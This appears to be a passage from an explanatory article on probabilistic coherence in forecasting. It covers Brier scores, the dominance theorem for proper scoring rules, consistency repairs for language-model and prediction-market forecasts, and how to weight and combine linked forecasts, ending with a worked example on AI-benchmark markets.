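The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the result, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. The equal-weight repair lowers the total for the two questions whatever happens:

| Outcome | 40% and 30% | 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| S and L both resolve Yes | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| L resolves Yes, S resolves No | 0.65 | 0.545 |
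| S and L both resolve No | 0.25 | 0.245 |

A graph with the probability of S on the horizontal axis and that of L on the vertical axis shows why. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the actual outcome. The original forecast lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners.

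Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If a set is already coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

The theorem holds for any continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that people minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who believes 60% expects a Brier score of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.2425 from reporting 65%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and result isn't proper, because the same person would expect 0.48 from reporting 60% and 0.47 from reporting 65%. The theorem applies when the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on each question, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination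 Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to some rules that score a whole set of forecasts in other ways.

The best correction depends slightly on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score that the arbitrage measure is based on, both forecasts move to about 34.8% instead of 35%.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

The guaranteed gain is small. For two equally weighted questions, it is half the square of the gap, so it is only 0.005 for a 10-point violation and 0.0002 for a 2-point violation.

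The guarantee also applies only to the total score. If both questions resolve No, the score for L gets worse, from 0.09 to 0.1225, while the score for S improves by slightly more. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an election example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The repair moves both to 45%. If the true chances were 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse, but the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025 because the second forecast improves by more.

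Unequal weights usually remove the guarantee of a lower total in every outcome. With both questions at 37.5%, the ordinary total is 0.281 if both resolve No, worse than the original 0.25. For this pair, a common value reduces the total in every outcome only if it lies between about 34.8% and 35.4%. The case for 37.5% depends on the judgement that S is probably more accurate, which can be wrong.

The repaired pair is also hard to believe. If both questions are at 35%, the conditional share is 100%, so there is no chance that a score reaches the lower threshold but misses the higher one. Hardly anyone would forecast that for thresholds of 80% and 90% on a benchmark. The repair makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, but the forecaster still has to estimate how far apart the two probabilities should be.

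### Consistent language models and accurate ones

If coherent forecasts score better in total, making a forecaster's answers consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues compared language models and found that those with larger consistency violations tended to have worse Brier scores, though the strength of the link depended on the consistency check.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
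|---|---|---|
| Cond (conditional probabilities) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Consequence (stricter and looser) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

These figures use the arbitrage measure. Consequence, the check that matters most for thresholds and deadlines, is a weak guide to accuracy. Part of every correlation probably reflects general ability, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The number of forecasters was also small.

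The researchers then built ArbitrageForecaster, which tries to make a model more accurate by adjusting its forecasts. For each question, it writes linked questions and asks the model for a forecast on each. It treats the forecasts as market prices, finds the coherent prices to which an arbitrageur would move them, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. They built it on GPT-4o mini and used the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks, but did not try Consequence.

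The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used. They weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, and the program moves both to 50%. If the event happens, the total Brier score improves from 0.52 to 0.50, as the theorem guarantees. But the score for the original question worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, so a test that scores only that question shows a loss.

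It doesn't contradict the correlations either, which compare different models. A model that understands how events are connected tends to give answers that are both consistent and accurate, but adjusting a weaker model's answers afterwards adds no knowledge of the events. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the events and answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks.

The program also didn't make its answers fully consistent with each other. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of one question, averaging each answer with the next gives about 55% for the first wording and 65% for the second, which are still 10 points apart.

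### Giving coherent people more weight

Consistency can be more useful for deciding whose forecasts to trust than for correcting the forecasts. In several studies that Mellers and colleagues review, people solved coherence problems before forecasting real events. Giving more weight to the people with better coherence scores improved the accuracy of the group forecast by more than 30% over a simple average.

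Most studies of individuals, however, find only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. Both findings can be true, because even a weak signal can help if it identifies inattentive people in a large group. A simple average is also easy to beat. The Good Judgment Project beat it by more than 50% in its first year, using better forecasters, training, teams and statistical adjustments (Tetlock, 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*).

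Mellers and colleagues also tested whether accurate forecasters are more coherent. In two surveys, superforecasters did as well as or better than regular forecasters and students on coherence problems. But the superforecasters had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so the result can't show that a natural gift for coherence made the superforecasters accurate.

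A site that stores individual forecasts could give more weight to people who answered both linked questions and whose forecasts were in the right order. Outsiders usually see only the median or the price, so they have to judge each crowd as a whole.

### Letting a model read the reasoning

Recent language models can follow the rules for linked forecasts, but they don't always do so when they answer each question separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive markets correctly. But when Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 linked questions one at a time, its probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. The model could search the web and wrote down its reasons for each forecast.

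The researchers wanted to repair these forecasts using the reasons behind them as well as the numbers. For each question, another model wrote a negation, a set of alternatives and a chain of stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on questions with known results, then read the whole group and revised each forecast. The test covered 1,587 questions that ForecastBench, a public benchmark, released between May and July 2026.

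| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads linked questions and reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Same, with ten forecasts of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts of one question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Closest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

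The equal-weight repair, which uses the closest coherent set of forecasts, improved accuracy a little. GPT-5.1 also removed every violation when told to, but its forecasts got worse. This can happen because changing the wrong number can still satisfy the rules.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that improving both consistency and accuracy depends on the reasoning. The second row supports this, but the third row suggests that the linked questions contributed little to accuracy. A model that read ten separate arguments about the same question did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The linked questions mainly made the answers more consistent. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites another case where combining forecasts helped without any consistency rule. In 2024, the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd.

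The study also gives a reason to doubt equal weights. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although a question and its negation are equally hard. If this gap is typical, the forecast for the original wording deserves more weight than the forecast for the negated one.

A person comparing two markets can use the comments, the rules and the recent news in place of the reasoning. If traders on the stricter question are discussing a model released last week, and the last comment on the looser question is a year old, the forecaster has learned something the two prices could not show.

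### What should set the weights

When two forecasts estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, each should get a weight proportional to one over the square of its typical error. If one is usually off by 5 points and the other by 10, the weights are 4 to 1. For the pair at 40% and 30%, if S is the more reliable forecast at 40%, both should move to 38%. Nobody knows the typical errors exactly, but several features of a question give some idea of them.

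Heavy trading makes it harder for one person to distort a market's price. But ten times the trading doesn't justify ten times the weight, because many of the traders rely on the same news. A small market may also be less accurate than a group of good forecasters who don't trade. Tetlock said that superforecasters beat his project's own prediction market by roughly 25–30%, but that nobody had shown they could reliably beat heavily traded markets.

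Older forecasts deserve less weight. The Good Judgment Project's method gave more weight to recent forecasts by its best forecasters. Suppose a forecast was off by about 10 points when it was made, and news has since moved the right answer by about 5 points a month in unpredictable directions. After nine months the typical error is √(10² + 9 × 5²), or about 18 points. A forecast made today with a 10-point error would deserve more than three times the weight.

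**Incentives.** *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* estimates that traders on Polymarket made about $40 million from arbitrage within markets and between linked ones. This shows that people with money at stake look for contradictions and that prices contained many of them. A proper scoring rule can encourage honesty without money. Reputation is less reliable. In the discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod noted that an analyst who says 100% and is right becomes "the go-to person". Someone who says 95% gets less credit, so a public forecast may be more extreme than the belief behind it.

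Betting against an event with a distant deadline locks up traders' money, which can keep Yes at several cents even when they consider the event almost impossible, as with Polymarket's question on the return of Jesus Christ. A forecaster therefore can't treat that price as a valid minimum for the probability of a looser question.

When the forecaster can estimate the distortion, it is better to correct the price before using it than to lower its weight. A lower weight makes sense for errors that could go either way, but this distortion pushes very low prices up and very high prices down.

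### Counting the same evidence twice

The rule of weighting by error assumes that the two forecasts make separate mistakes. Traders in one market may already be watching the other, and then part of the evidence is the same. Let a and b be the typical errors of the first and second forecasts, and let c be the covariance of their errors, which measures how far they go wrong together. The best weight for the second forecast is

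(a² − c) / (a² + b² − 2c)

With errors of 9 and 18 points and no covariance, the second forecast gets 20% of the weight. If people in the second market copy the first and add random noise, the covariance equals a². The second forecast then gets zero weight because it adds no information to the first, even if its price looks reasonable.

Shared evidence also affects how to read agreement. Suppose two crowds start from even odds on an event, and each arrives at 70%. If both relied on the same announcement, the combined forecast should be 70%. If their evidence is independent, each crowd's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the combined forecast should be about 84%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that weighted averages are underconfident in the second case, especially when forecasters have very different information, and recommends moving the average towards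 the extremes.

In the forecasting tournaments, Tetlock's project pushed the combined forecasts of large, varied groups towards 0 or 100%. It usually left forecasts from superforecasters unchanged, because superforecasters already knew each other's arguments. People who trade on AI milestones read many of the same announcements and leaderboards, so two markets that agree are usually closer to one source of evidence than to two.

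### A worked update

Suppose that in August a forecaster wants the probability that a model will score at least 80% on a benchmark by 31 December. The market on that question has 12 traders, and its price has been 35% since the last trade nine months ago. A newer market, opened in June, asks whether a model will score at least 90% on the same benchmark by 31 October. It has millions of dollars in trading and stands at 42%, even though it requires a higher score by an earlier date.

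The forecaster first checks the rules. The new question accepts a score that a company announces, while the old one accepts only scores on the leaderboard run by the benchmark's makers. A company could announce 91% in October and still not be on the leaderboard in December. The forecaster gives a 3% chance that the new question resolves Yes and the old one No. The new market settles within three months, so having money locked up until then hardly affects its price.

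That puts the minimum for the old question at 42% − 3%, or 39%, so the displayed 35% is too low if the new price is right. But 39% would be the right forecast only if the old question could not resolve Yes without the new one. It should be higher, because the old question could also resolve Yes alone if the best score is 85%, or if 90% arrives in November.

To go further, the forecaster needs the conditional share, which can't be calculated from the two prices. Dividing 39% by the old price of 35% would give a share above 100%, and using the old price at all would be circular. The forecaster instead estimates the share from how quickly records on similar benchmarks have risen from 80% to 90%, and settles on the following range.

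| Share | Weight | Probability of the old question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 49% |

Each probability is 39% divided by the share, and their weighted average is 56%. To check this, the forecaster estimates how likely the old question is to resolve Yes if the new one resolves No. An estimate of 30% gives 39% + 58% × 30%, which is also 56%.

The last step is to weight this estimate against the old price. The new market's price might be off by 5 points, which becomes about 7 after dividing by a share of 0.7. The uncertainty about the share adds about 6 more, and the two combine to roughly 9 points. The old price has a typical error of about 18 points, from the calculation for a nine-month-old forecast above. The weights are therefore 4 to 1:

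(4 × 56% + 35%) / 5 = 52%

The forecaster should move the old question from 35% to about 52%, well past the minimum. The new market can stay at 42%. The two forecasts imply a share of 39/52, or 75%, which is within the table's range.

This treats the old price as separate evidence. Traders in the old market can't have copied the new one, since they last traded before it opened. But traders in the new market may have seen the old price and taken it into account. If they did, the forecaster should leave the old price out and use 56%.
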